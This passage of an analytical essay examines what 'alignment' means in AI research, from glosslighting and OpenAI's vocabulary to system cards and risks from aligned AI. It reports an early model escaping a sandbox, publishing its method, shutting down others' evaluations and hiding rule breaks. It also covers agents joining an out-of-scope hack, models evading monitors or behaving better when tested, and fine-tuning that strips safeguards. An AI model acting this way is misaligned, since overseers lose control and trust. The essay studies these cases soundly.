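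Companies have less incentive to do alignment work that customers can't see, and an incentive to avoid it when it makes a product worse. Researchers call this loss of performance an "alignment tax". Leike said that a chatbot that was more aligned but seemed much less capable would have a hard time in the market. Companies therefore have good reason to put hundreds of people on alignment work that helps sell products. Most of the public will hear the word "alignment" in connection with that work, which can change the word's meaning without anyone planning it.

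In December 2022, Christiano worried that companies would use alignment to train extremely timid chatbots, and that frustrated users would come to equate the whole problem with "making AI systems inoffensive", which would damage the field. Casper, in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, accepts this worry but resists drawing a sharp line between the two kinds of work.

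### Glosslighting

Ambiguity can also benefit the speaker. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) begin with polysemy, where one word has several related meanings. This is usually innocent, since listeners can tell from context which meaning is intended. It becomes strategic when a speaker can convey different meanings to different audiences, or can later deny having meant one of them.

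Their example of deniability is George W. Bush, who used to cite *Dred Scott*, a notorious ruling on slavery, as a decision the Supreme Court had got wrong. Opponents of abortion could take this as a hint that he was willing to see *Roe v. Wade* overturned, but he hadn't mentioned *Roe* and could deny the hint.

LaCroix and colleagues coined the term "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for a version of this that uses technical vocabulary. The speaker uses a word that experts have redefined, lets it evoke its familiar meaning, and can retreat to the expert definition if challenged. LaCroix and colleagues say that "alignment" suggests moral harmony between AI systems and human values in public debate, but in the laboratory usually means doing well on a narrow proxy, such as a reward model's score. A company could tell the public that its model is aligned and, if someone objected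 that the model had no morals, reply that it meant only the score.

Glosslighting doesn't require an intention to deceive. LaCroix and colleagues call ambiguity strategic if people can foresee its misleading effects and institutions reward it, even when the speaker sincerely means only the technical sense. They add that caveats and scare quotes don't remove the speaker's responsibility. By this standard, Ouyang and colleagues might have been glosslighting, even though they said on the second page of their paper whose preferences they had used.

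That seems too strict. A researcher who defines a term clearly is behaving differently from a company that relies on nobody reading the definition, yet "glosslighting" is an accusatory label for both. But if disclaimers don't reach the public, changing the word may be the only thing that works. LaCroix and colleagues suggest replacing "alignment" with a description of how closely a model's outputs match the preferences of its developers or users, which is clumsy but much harder to misunderstand. Some of their other replacements are partisan, such as "speculative (non-existent) scaling trajectory" for "superintelligence".

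Their argument shows that "alignment" could work in this way, but they don't test what the public or politicians understand by the word, and in discussing it they quote no company making the retreat. Krueger's list of confusions about alignment partly supports them, since he finds that each one makes the situation seem better than it is. But loose wording can also make the situation seem worse. *Dreams of AI alignment*, a critique from inside the field, complains that much of the case for accidental AI catastrophe "comes down to a set of subtle word games". LaCroix and colleagues would at least partly agree, because they think loaded terms inflate both hype and panic.

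### Ten years of OpenAI's vocabulary

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied OpenAI's own writing in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*. They collected 424 articles from the news and research sections of OpenAI's website, covering December 2015 to July 2025, and 30 research publications that mention ethics. They grouped related words, such as "safe", "safely" and "safety", into 75 concepts and counted how often each concept appeared each year. They also used software to group two- and three-word phrases by meaning, and read the documents that mentioned ethics to see how OpenAI used the word. These are some of the counts for the website.

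| Concept | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 16 | 30 | 121 | 27 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 0 | 11 | 19 | 9 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Policy | 143 | 83 | 27 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |
| Ethics | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

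The counts aren't adjusted for how much OpenAI published each year, so comparing the two words within a year is safer than comparing one word across years. Use of "alignment" rose sharply in 2022, the year of InstructGPT, when it was nearly as common as "safety", but by 2024 "safety" was 17 times as common. In OpenAI's public writing, at least, "alignment" didn't replace "safety". OpenAI also changed the label on one of its best-known statements, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety".

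The phrases around "safety" also changed, as the word came to describe company procedures as well as research problems. From 2016 to 2018 they included "concrete safety problem", which a researcher might say. The count for 2019 partly reflects Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for testing AI systems. Wilfley and colleagues found "safety risk" and "safety security committee" in 2023 and 2024, and "safety check" and "safety testing" by mid-2025.

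The meaning of "policy" changed even more. In 2017 and 2018, OpenAI mostly used it as a technical term from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, in phrases like "policy gradient". By 2023 and 2024, OpenAI was writing about "usage policy" and "policy proposals". The word's count fell after 2017 and had nearly returned to its earlier level by 2024, so someone looking only at the counts would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's interest in government had fallen and then recovered.

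Wilfley and colleagues don't separate the senses of "alignment" in the same way. They report phrases such as "alignment research" and "deliberative alignment", which could refer to today's chatbots or to future superintelligence. Their study therefore shows when OpenAI adopted the word on its website, but not how much its meaning changed.

They draw the stronger conclusion that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and alignment, and thereby favoured technical staff over social scientists and affected communities. Only 16 of the 424 articles used "ethics" or a related word, but a company can discuss bias or child protection without calling it ethics, and word counts can't show who lost influence.

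### The normal price of success

Most of this looks ordinary to the linguist Liberman, who describes "alignment" on Language Log as an old word that has been "finding new meanings and broader uses" for decades. In a quick search of research literature, he found 19,000 results containing it for 1970 to 1974 and 1.2 million for 2010 to 2014, a 64-fold rise, while results for the common word "results" rose less than fourfold. Nearly all of that growth came before the word caught on in AI. Managers now also tell their staff that they are "totally aligned", which isn't considered a misuse of a technical term.

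On this view, a word's meaning will inevitably drift when a busy profession adopts it. A participant in the 2023 debate over Krueger's proposal argued that anyone who wants a mainstream term for catastrophic risk must first make the idea of catastrophic risk mainstream, and should expect the term to weaken in the process. Even "catastrophic risk" might end up describing accidents that kill dozens of people. If so, any new term coined to replace a diluted one will eventually be diluted too.

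Christiano argues that people who define alignment by good outcomes can't complain when the word's meaning drifts. By the same reasoning, a company that considers a polite and useful chatbot a good outcome can call its work alignment. He thinks it is lame to get angry at the labs about this. But his argument doesn't answer Krueger, who wants the narrow sense and objects that researchers no longer distinguish between what an AI does and what it wants.

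It is normal for a word's meaning to drift, but the drift can still cause harm. "Policy" changed its meaning on OpenAI's website without misleading anyone, since no reader will mistake a policy gradient for a law. The meanings of "alignment" are much closer to each other, and the context often doesn't settle which one a speaker means.

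## Does "alignment" name one problem or several?

In *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’*, Grietzer (2024) argues that the many meanings of "alignment" do not all refer to parts of a single problem. If they did, having many meanings would do little harm, since progress on one part would usually help with the others. The essay lists six problems, each of which someone in the field calls "the alignment problem". It draws on internal notes by Tushita Jha, Grietzer's colleague at the AI Objectives Institute, which works to direct AI towards human autonomy and flourishing.

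| Problem | An example of work on it |
|---|---|
| Preventing AI agents from taking over | Tests of whether a model schemes against its overseers |
| Making AI's reasoning intelligible to people | "Eliciting latent knowledge", research on getting a model to report what it knows |
| Making AI good at the tasks people specify | InstructGPT |
| Making AI strengthen human agency instead of eroding it | Studies of how recommender systems shape what their users want |
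| Teaching advanced AI agents a human utility function | Assistance games, in which a machine infers what a person wants from limited signals |
| Making AI lead to good systemic and long-term outcomes | Research on "gradual disempowerment", the slow loss of human influence over society |

A human utility function would be a complete measure of how much people value each possible outcome.

Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. In the discussion below the essay, Jha gave the example of an AI that keeps people happy while making every decision for them. Such an AI would avoid a hostile takeover but leave people without any agency.

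Grietzer thinks the shared word hides disagreements about how the problems are related. Many mainstream researchers count making AI more reliable as progress on alignment, while people worried about AI takeover dismiss this work as capabilities research labeled as safety. To settle this, both sides would have to explain how they think reliability relates to takeover, but they can avoid doing so because they both use the word "alignment".

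### The Berkeley Model

The essay mainly criticizes a view it calls the Berkeley Model, after work that CHAI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, consolidated in the late 2010s. On this view, advanced AI agents with a human utility function are aligned, and all others will be motivated to take over or eliminate humanity. Teaching an AI human values would then be effectively necessary to prevent a takeover and effectively sufficient for a good future. The other five problems would either disappear once that one is solved or matter only as steps towards solving it.

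Grietzer admits that these assumptions no longer dominate technical research, but thinks they still influence how people talk about strategy. Grietzer doesn't name anyone who holds the whole view, and CHAI's own research doesn't quite fit it. In an assistance game, the machine starts out uncertain about what the person wants. In a related model, the off-switch game, that uncertainty gives it a reason to let people turn it off. A machine like this could be safe long before it had learned a complete utility function. The Berkeley Model therefore probably describes a habit of thought better than it describes Berkeley's research.

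### Can engineers load any values they like?

The Berkeley Model assumes that engineers can work out how to align an AI without knowing which values someone will later choose. Grietzer calls this assumption "content indifference". Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) had already questioned it, calling it the "simple thesis", and noted that it can lead people to postpone the philosophical questions.

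One reason for doubt is that reinforcement learning trains a system to get as much reward as possible, which suits some values better than others. Gabriel suggests that we might want an AI to treat people with sufficient respect but not excessive deference. A system that maximised respect would be too deferential. *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021) agrees that engineers might best meet some moral demands by technical means that don't involve rewards.

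Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, ran a more direct test. They took 66 values from the constitution in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave, and trained four open models on one value at a time. They then measured how training on one value affected a model's adherence to each of the others:

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and (a′ − a) / a otherwise

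Here a is the model's score on the other value before training, and a′ is its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives G = 0.5, because training closed half the gap between 0.6 and the maximum score of 1.

Training on a value consistently moved the models towards that value, as content indifference would predict. But it also affected other values, in ways that were hard to predict from the values' descriptions. The similarity between two descriptions correlated with G at only 0.05, compared with 0.45 for the best measures based on the models' internal activity. Liu and colleagues also trained a model separately on each of 64 sets of six values. When they inserted a reply that violated those values into the conversation, models trained on more coherent sets were more likely to return to them.

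The training method mattered too. Liu and colleagues trained some models on pairs of better and worse answers, and others on example answers written for the purpose. Public collections of answer pairs contained too little material on 17 of the 66 values, so they could teach those only with example answers. This fits Grietzer's suggestion that some values may be easy to reach with one training method and hard with another, although here more data might solve the problem.

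Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, found similar differences in two small models. In a Llama model with three billion parameters, changing the prompt was enough to shift six of ten broad values, including achievement and benevolence, but shifting power and tradition took further training. The value they call stimulation shifted with a prompt in the Llama model but needed training in a Qwen model, so how hard a value was to shift depended partly on the model.

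These findings suggest that engineers shouldn't perfect a technique first and choose the values later, because the choice affects what else a model learns and how firmly it holds to its training. They don't show that any values are impossible to instil. The experiments also used values simple enough to test in a single exchange, and a complete human utility function might behave quite differently. Grietzer has since taken a more radical position in *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, February 2026), which argues that rational AIs shouldn't have goals at all and should instead act within practices that have their own standards, as people do.

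### Is learning human values the hard part?

Grietzer doubts that value learning is necessary for safety. People manage to be respectful and helpful to their friends without fully knowing what those friends care about, so an AI might too.

Friendship is weaker evidence than it looks, because friends already share many values through biology and upbringing, which the builders of an AI can't take for granted. Friends also can't usually seize power over everyone else. But the conclusion may still be right for systems with moderate abilities. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that we don't need AIs whose long-term motivations we would be happy to see optimised extremely hard, especially at the intermediate levels of capability that immediate alignment work deals with.

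Value learning may also be insufficient, because an AI can understand what people want without caring about it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation by the AI testing organisation METR into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The AI agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack but took part anyway. One wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but that they should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

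A defender of the Berkeley Model could reply that an aligned AI must have human values as well as know them. In an assistance game, the machine's payoff is by definition the same as the person's, so it can't understand the person's wishes and be indifferent to them. This is a fair reply about the theory, but in practice engineers have to train a neural network to have that payoff, and they have no reliable way to check whether they have succeeded.

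Grietzer also points out that an AI product may not have a single place to put its values. A chatbot's behaviour depends on the language model, its RLHF training, the prompts and plug-ins a company adds, the interface, and the habits of its users. Researchers could test whether the language model can complete complicated sentences about ethics and still learn little about how the whole product affects people.

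### Can social context be ignored?

The AI Objectives Institute's late founder, Peter Eckersley, feared that markets would favour powerful profit-maximising AI systems that harm the public good. If he was right, the values AI systems end up with will depend heavily on who builds them and why, even if researchers find a perfect method for instilling values.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) gives an example from predictive policing. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crimes, so the software learns from past arrests. Police make more arrests where they patrol more. The software sends them back to the same neighbourhoods, and the new arrests seem to confirm its predictions. This loop involves the police department as well as the software, so an engineer who examined only the software would miss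 part of it.

Social context can also change the values that developers try to align AI with. Großmann suggests that widespread interaction with AI might gradually make people more willing to accept AI agency. Developers would then be aligning their systems with values those systems had helped create.

This objection is strong for AI that people control, but weaker for AI they don't. Grietzer acknowledges that an advanced AI can inherit a company's profit motive only if it is at least minimally controllable. After an AI takeover, the AI's own goals would matter much more than market incentives. Someone who expects a takeover can therefore agree with nearly all of the essay's claims about institutions and still think preventing a takeover comes first.

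### Other ways to divide the word

A simpler division than Grietzer's list separates aimability, roughly the ability to hit a target, from goalcraft, the choice of a good one. When the person who proposed the two terms polled Twitter users, respondents were about evenly split over which one "alignment" meant. The argument for separating them is that people can work on aimability without choosing a goal, just as someone can design a car engine without knowing where the owner will drive. This assumes content indifference, but the results from Liu and colleagues suggest that the choice of goal partly affects how aiming works. The distinction also leaves no obvious place for AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a system whose goal is to cause it.

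In *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue that researchers disagree about both what to align and what to align it with. They describe three ideals. Under "task reliability", researchers try to make an AI's measurable behaviour match its developers' intentions. Under "social judiciousness", they judge deployed systems in realistic settings by an outside moral standard. Under "takeover avoidance", they want a future superhuman system to have goals that don't lead to a takeover.

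Jha and colleagues say these ideals can conflict. Making a model less likely to invent facts will please people worried about misinformation, but it may not please those worried about takeover. A better-informed model might also understand its own situation better, which could help it deceive its overseers or deliberately do badly on tests. Training a model to write only inoffensive reasoning could make it more pleasant for users but also teach it to hide its intentions.

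One system could be reliable, be good for society and have no tendency to try to take over, even if some techniques help with one of these and hurt another. Similarly, health is a coherent goal even though a drug can help the heart and harm the kidneys. Jha and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that no single ideal can unite the three. They also don't measure the conflicts. They leave open whether reducing invented facts makes models better at scheming, and they accept that some techniques, such as filtering training data, could serve more than one ideal with little downside.

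In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) compare "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term that can unite people because it has no fixed meaning. Hardly anyone objects to aligning AI with human values, but the vagueness becomes a problem when researchers have to tell people how to rate a model's answers. Kirk and colleagues classify these instructions by whether raters judge something broad, such as which answer is better, or named qualities such as honesty, and by whether researchers define the standard in detail or let raters interpret it. Google, for example, gave raters detailed definitions of safety for one of its chatbots, while Anthropic asked for helpful and harmless answers but mostly let its crowdworkers decide what that meant. Another research team asked raters whether an edited answer was better aligned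 "with human values".

This is a useful way to describe datasets, but "empty" seems wrong for the wider debate, where "alignment" has too many meanings rather than none. The six problems on Grietzer's list are all fairly definite.

LaCroix borrows an idea from economics, the principal-agent problem, in which someone (the principal) delegates a task to someone else (the agent) who may not do what the principal wants. Misalignment can arise because the AI's formal objective fails to capture the real one, because people don't know enough about the AI to check it, or because the people it affects want different things. Fixing one of these problems doesn't necessarily fix the others. LaCroix concludes that a system can be aligned only to some degree and relative to particular people. Talk of "solving" alignment is therefore a category mistake, because alignment is a class of problems that institutions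 have to keep managing. A narrow system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is relatively easy to align because its objective is precise and few people have a direct stake in it.

This account fits AI takeover least well. LaCroix says that AI systems have no values apart from the objectives people program into them, and treats the problem of a system learning the wrong goal as mainly one of information. But a hostile AI would still be hostile if its overseers knew everything about it, and that knowledge would help them only if they could still stop it.

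| Division | Meeting a given standard | Choosing the standard | Preventing takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grietzer | Reliability on specified tasks | Mostly under human agency and long-term outcomes | A separate problem |
| Aimability and goalcraft | Aimability | Goalcraft | Mostly aimability |
| Jha and colleagues | Task reliability | Mostly social judiciousness | A separate ideal |
| Kirk and colleagues | Ratings of a model's answers | Who picks and defines the qualities that raters judge | Not covered |
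| LaCroix | Objectives and information | Conflicts between principals | Split between objectives and information |

All five distinguish, at least roughly, between meeting a standard and choosing one. They disagree most about AI takeover, so people who fear it and people who don't will probably keep dividing the subject differently.

### What does RLHF align?

RLHF, the technique OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, counts as a different kind of achievement under each way of dividing up alignment. On Grietzer's list, it mainly makes AI better at the tasks people specify. It also relates to learning human values, since the reward model predicts people's preferences, but contractors' comparisons of answers don't provide a human utility function. RLHF doesn't make the model's reasoning intelligible. It helps prevent an AI takeover only if a model that gives answers people like also acquires goals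 they would like.

Someone who divides alignment into aimability and goalcraft would call RLHF aimability, with a little goalcraft in choosing and instructing the contractors. Jha and colleagues classify InstructGPT under task reliability. Kirk and colleagues wouldn't classify RLHF itself, because researchers can use it with any kind of rating.

For LaCroix, RLHF works on the objective but does little about missing information, and it usually handles conflicts between people badly because it smooths over their differences. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer answer B. A reward model that fits their choices exactly gives A a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the ideal result of the reinforcement learning is

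P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.41/β))

where β is the strength of the penalty for differing from the original model. With β at 1, the trained model gives answer A 60 percent of the time, so it reproduces the raters' disagreement. With β at 0.1, it gives A 98 percent of the time, and the minority's preference almost disappears. The smoothing therefore depends on how hard developers optimise the reward as well as on RLHF itself.

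Developers now combine RLHF-style reward models with other methods, but still use the same broad vocabulary. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training an "alignment teacher" to instil human values, and it lists safety, accuracy, instruction-following and helpfulness among them. The training used automatic checks, written criteria applied by a judge, and reward models calibrated to human judgments. At least two of these "values", accuracy and instruction-following, are what Jha and colleagues would call task reliability. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises research on value alignment for rarely trying to define values.

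### In defence of the broad word

One reader of Grietzer's essay compared "alignment" to "ethics". Someone who studies ethics might be designing a system for allocating donated organs, recording a people's moral beliefs, or asking whether moral claims can be true. "Ethics" covers all of these and is still more informative than "philosophy".

Another reader wanted to keep "alignment" and be more specific when necessary. This reader looked for existing names for the six problems and easily found "interpretability" and "value alignment". For reliability on tasks, the reader could suggest only "AI safety?", and for good long-term outcomes, nothing. Adding a qualifier can often remove the confusion, but people would first have to agree on qualifiers for some of the problems.

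Jha accepted that a name for the whole family of problems would be useful, but worried that people would talk past each other. For example, a workshop at ICML, a major machine learning conference, used "alignment" mostly to mean reliability on tasks.

The comparison with ethics is a convincing defence of "alignment" as the name of a field. It is a less convincing defence of "aligned" and "solved", which people use to pass judgment. Nobody would say a hospital had solved ethics by finding a fair way to allocate kidneys, but people do call a chatbot aligned because it follows instructions.

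These judgments matter in policy. Jha and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without separating their three ideals. An auditor might therefore test a model for demographic bias when the regulator was worried about its ability to copy itself. Großmann quotes MIRI's demand that AI development stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". The halt might be short if this meant only that AI should reliably do its tasks, but it would never end if it meant alignment as LaCroix describes it. MIRI presumably means that nobody should build a superintelligence until people know how to keep it from destroying them, and saying this directly would be clearer.

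## If an AI system is called aligned, will the outcome be good?

When a developer calls a new model aligned, a listener may conclude that the model will do good, or at least no great harm. This assumes that a model that behaved well in tests has the aims its developers intended, that it will keep to those aims in situations nobody tested, and that an AI that keeps to them will have good effects. The first two assumptions depend on evidence about the model, but the third would be doubtful even if that evidence were perfect.

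### How do developers know?

In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger defines "the assurance problem" as how to tell whether an AI is trustworthy. He considers this separate from the problem of making an AI trustworthy, and potentially much harder. Developers train a model by trial and error instead of programming its goals, which makes it hard to find out what those goals are. Krueger compares this training to teaching a dog tricks with treats. When a company calls a model aligned, he says, it really means that, to the company, the model seems aligned. He thinks developers are unwilling to justify such claims properly and couldn't if they tried.

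He also objects to treating alignment as all or nothing. AIs have never been perfectly aligned, so the question is how aligned they need to be, and nobody knows the answer.

System cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model, provide some evidence on both complaints. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described the model as the company's best-aligned so far on essentially every dimension Anthropic could measure. It added that the model probably also posed "the greatest alignment-related risk of any model" the company had released.

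Some of the evidence for that risk came from accidents. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape from a secured computer and send the researcher a message. The model escaped, gained broad access to the internet, and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. When another researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, it shut down everyone's similar evaluations, despite warnings to be careful. In rare cases, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

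Before letting staff use the model widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, its first of this kind, and the model passed. Anthropic later admitted that it hadn't known how much risk these versions of the model posed. Its automated tests had trouble imitating long working sessions on networked computers, where the worst behaviour occurred. This is an example of the assurance problem, because the model had seemed aligned in the situations Anthropic thought to test.

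### How a better-aligned model can be riskier

Anthropic explains the paradox by comparing AI models to mountain guides. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the expert for harder climbs in more dangerous places. Similarly, a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong. Ordinary users often find its solutions hard to follow, and because it usually does well, people give it more freedom and watch it less closely.

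The expected harm from misaligned behaviour is roughly a product:

expected harm = tasks × failure rate × share of failures nobody stops × damage per failure

As an invented example, suppose a new model fails a tenth as often as the old one, but people give it five times as many tasks, they miss twice as large a share of its failures, and each missed failure does three times as much damage. The expected harm is then 0.1 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 3 times what it was before. "Aligned" describes only the failure rate, which is one of these four factors.

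In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5, changing the stated alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the rest of the document. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported less misaligned behaviour in the automated audit than Mythos 5 had shown, but rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low".

| Claude model | Measured alignment | Anthropic's rating of alignment risk |
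|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Best so far on nearly every measure | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Mythos 5, as corrected in June 2026 | Worse than Mythos 5.1 in the automated audit | Very low |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Better than Mythos 5, slightly worse than Opus 5 | Low |

This time, Anthropic raised the rating because recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations made it less certain of its judgment. A risk rating can therefore go up because the developer has become less certain, even if the model has improved.

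### Degrees without a threshold

Krueger's complaint about yes-or-no language doesn't fit these documents very well, because Anthropic writes in comparisons, such as "best-aligned" and "slight regression". It also described another model, Opus 4.8, as having a similar profile to Mythos Preview. But comparisons between models don't show whether any of them is aligned enough. Anthropic warned in April that, without further progress, its methods could easily fail to prevent catastrophic behaviour in much more advanced systems.

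There may also be no single scale of alignment. Mythos 5.1 went along with human misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. It was also among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. If these abilities keep growing, it will become harder to establish that a model is aligned.

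Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what assurance currently consists of. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has failed to notice, is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support this one. Experience with earlier models and the alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately adversarial training and the training these models actually received each make it "somewhat unlikely".

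Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together. A model that recognised tests and behaved better during them could undermine the evidence from both alignment tests and experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists this possibility as a limitation of its argument.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card for Anthropic's next models, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is still low. But he calls risk ratings of this kind "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgment. He adds that the judgment is usually good.

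Krueger is therefore right that developers are giving an opinion when they call a system "aligned", but he is too harsh in calling them unwilling to justify it. Anthropic, at least, publishes hundreds of pages of evidence, some of it embarrassing, though it can't yet prove that its models are aligned.

### Would a truly aligned AI be enough?

In 2023, Krueger asked people to stop using "alignment" to mean existential safety. He gave several reasons why safety wouldn't be guaranteed even if the assurance problem were solved and everyone knew that an AI was really trying to do what its operator wanted.

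One worry was that a moderate improvement in alignment might mainly increase the demand for AI. Perfect alignment might make the world safer even if some steps towards it don't. Mythos Preview fits this worry. Anthropic's staff found it unusually reliable, so they used it more broadly, often gave it more access, and checked on it less often.

Krueger also argued that even perfect intent alignment could end badly. If everyone woke up tomorrow a million times smarter, he wrote, the world might end by noon. Each person's intelligence would still serve that person's aims, but thieves, armies and rival governments would pursue their existing aims with far greater power and might not have time to agree on new rules. This is an intuition rather than an argument, since people that intelligent might also be very good at making agreements.

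His other reasons concern the opposite mistake, assuming that only alignment can make the world safer. Governments can reduce existential risk through regulation and treaties, and engineers can reduce it through technical work other than alignment, such as developing better ways to verify what a system values.

### The danger of power itself

*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) goes further and argues that much alignment work brings the danger from artificial superintelligence (ASI) closer. ASI means AI that can outperform people at virtually any intellectual task and also act in the physical world. Nielsen thinks the basic danger is the power such systems would give people, whether or not a system ever escaped human control.

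Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking an ASI to design a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and evades vaccines. One real doomsday cult, Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with scientific training. Its attacks killed dozens, and police found that it had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Nielsen fears that ASI would greatly increase the supply of "apocalyptic competence".

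Nielsen doubts that aligning an ASI to refuse requests for dangerous knowledge would work for long. Armies, open-source developers and people who believe in unrestricted inquiry would draw the line between safe and dangerous knowledge in different places, and some would want a system without the refusals. Removing safeguards can also be cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an existing open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nielsen thinks the underlying problem is that alignment requires complicated restrictions that people must keep agreeing on, while understanding reality as deeply as possible is a clear goal.

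This concern draws on Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis". Nielsen asks whether there is some cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90 percent of people. Nobody knows of one yet. Nielsen's candidates include mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. If such technologies exist, ASI could help people find them much sooner. Nielsen thinks much alignment work speeds progress towards these capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them. Other developers can also reuse the techniques behind a safe model to build a less safe one more cheaply.

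RLHF is a good example of alignment work that speeds up AI, because it made language models much easier to sell. The size of this effect is harder to judge, since companies had plenty of other reasons to build more capable models. Nielsen's argument also depends on dangerous systems spreading. An ASI that was only intent-aligned would help the cultist, but one with better values would refuse, so the cultist would need access to a different system. If a few careful organisations controlled all the most powerful systems, those refusals would offer a lot of protection, but the organisations would have enormous power.

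The best reply, according to Nielsen, is that people could screen orders for synthetic DNA, use the police and intelligence agencies, and deal with problems as they arise, as they did with the hole in the ozone layer. They would also have ASI to help them. He agrees that this will work in the short term, but he fears that new capabilities could arrive too suddenly for institutions to adapt, and that some weapons are much easier to build than to defend against. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. The scientists who publicly gave up their work on mirror life offer a more hopeful example, because they recognised the danger before anyone had built a mirror organism.

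### Aligned with whom?

An aligned AI could also do harm by serving the wrong people or institutions. Krueger and his co-authors describe one version in their work on gradual disempowerment. AIs might end up aligned with institutions such as companies, whose fundamental goal is profit rather than people's welfare. At present, companies have some reason to keep people reasonably content because they need workers, and governments do because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of that work, these institutions could do less for people, even if every AI obeyed. Krueger also worries about sudden coups, in which a small group uses obedient AIs to seize power.

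Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that if people learn to make AIs pursue the goals they intend, they will mostly use them to increase their own consumption. He thinks aligning AI with people will have roughly the same effect as making them much richer, so he looks at how they spend money now. In 2019, the median American household devoted about 3.1 percent of its spending to voluntary gifts and charity. He doesn't expect the market to produce more benevolent AIs, because people hire workers to serve their own interests rather than humanity's.

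Barnett doesn't think selfishness is always bad, since a world in which everyone is rich and spends money on themselves may be no worse than one in which they spend it on each other. He worries about those who have no money to spend. Most people eat meat, even though many privately dislike the suffering it causes. Barnett thinks people might also accept the suffering of AIs if AIs capable of suffering turned out to be more productive. He therefore considers the moral value of alignment uncertain, and possibly negative.

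Wei Dai replied that people's selfish desires may be fairly easy to satisfy once everyone is extremely rich, which would leave most resources for moral purposes. He worried more about philosophical and strategic mistakes. Barnett answered that people today are far richer than their ancestors but don't obviously give away a larger share of their income.

The figure of 3.1 percent probably makes people look more selfish than they are. It leaves out taxes, which many people vote to keep and which pay for strangers' schools and pensions. Societies have also outlawed cruelty that their members might not have paid to prevent individually. But Barnett's main point doesn't depend on the exact figure. An AI that faithfully does what its owner wants will be about as good as the owner's wishes. In MacAskill's terms, alignment might secure humanity's survival and still leave the value of the future low.

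### Neither solvable nor sufficient?

Großmann combines several of these doubts with technical ones, in three claims that build on each other.

First, alignment isn't well defined. Großmann warns against calling an AI misaligned just because something bad happened. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, and transformers later caused great harm. The AI was aligned if we judge it by what its users knew and wanted at the time, but not if we judge it by the eventual result. If people can always reinterpret a bad result as "unintended", they can blame every failure on misalignment, and nobody will be able to test for it.

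Developers could avoid this by fixing a target in advance, but people disagree about what the target should be, their behaviour only partly shows what they want, and their values change. Even removing bias from a language model requires judgment. In one study, researchers removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Großmann responds to the proposal that a fair process could choose the principles by arguing that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

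This shows that "human values" is a poor specification, but a target can be defined even if people disagree about it. Großmann accepts that developers can specify a target for narrow tasks, such as keeping an agent to a list of approved actions.

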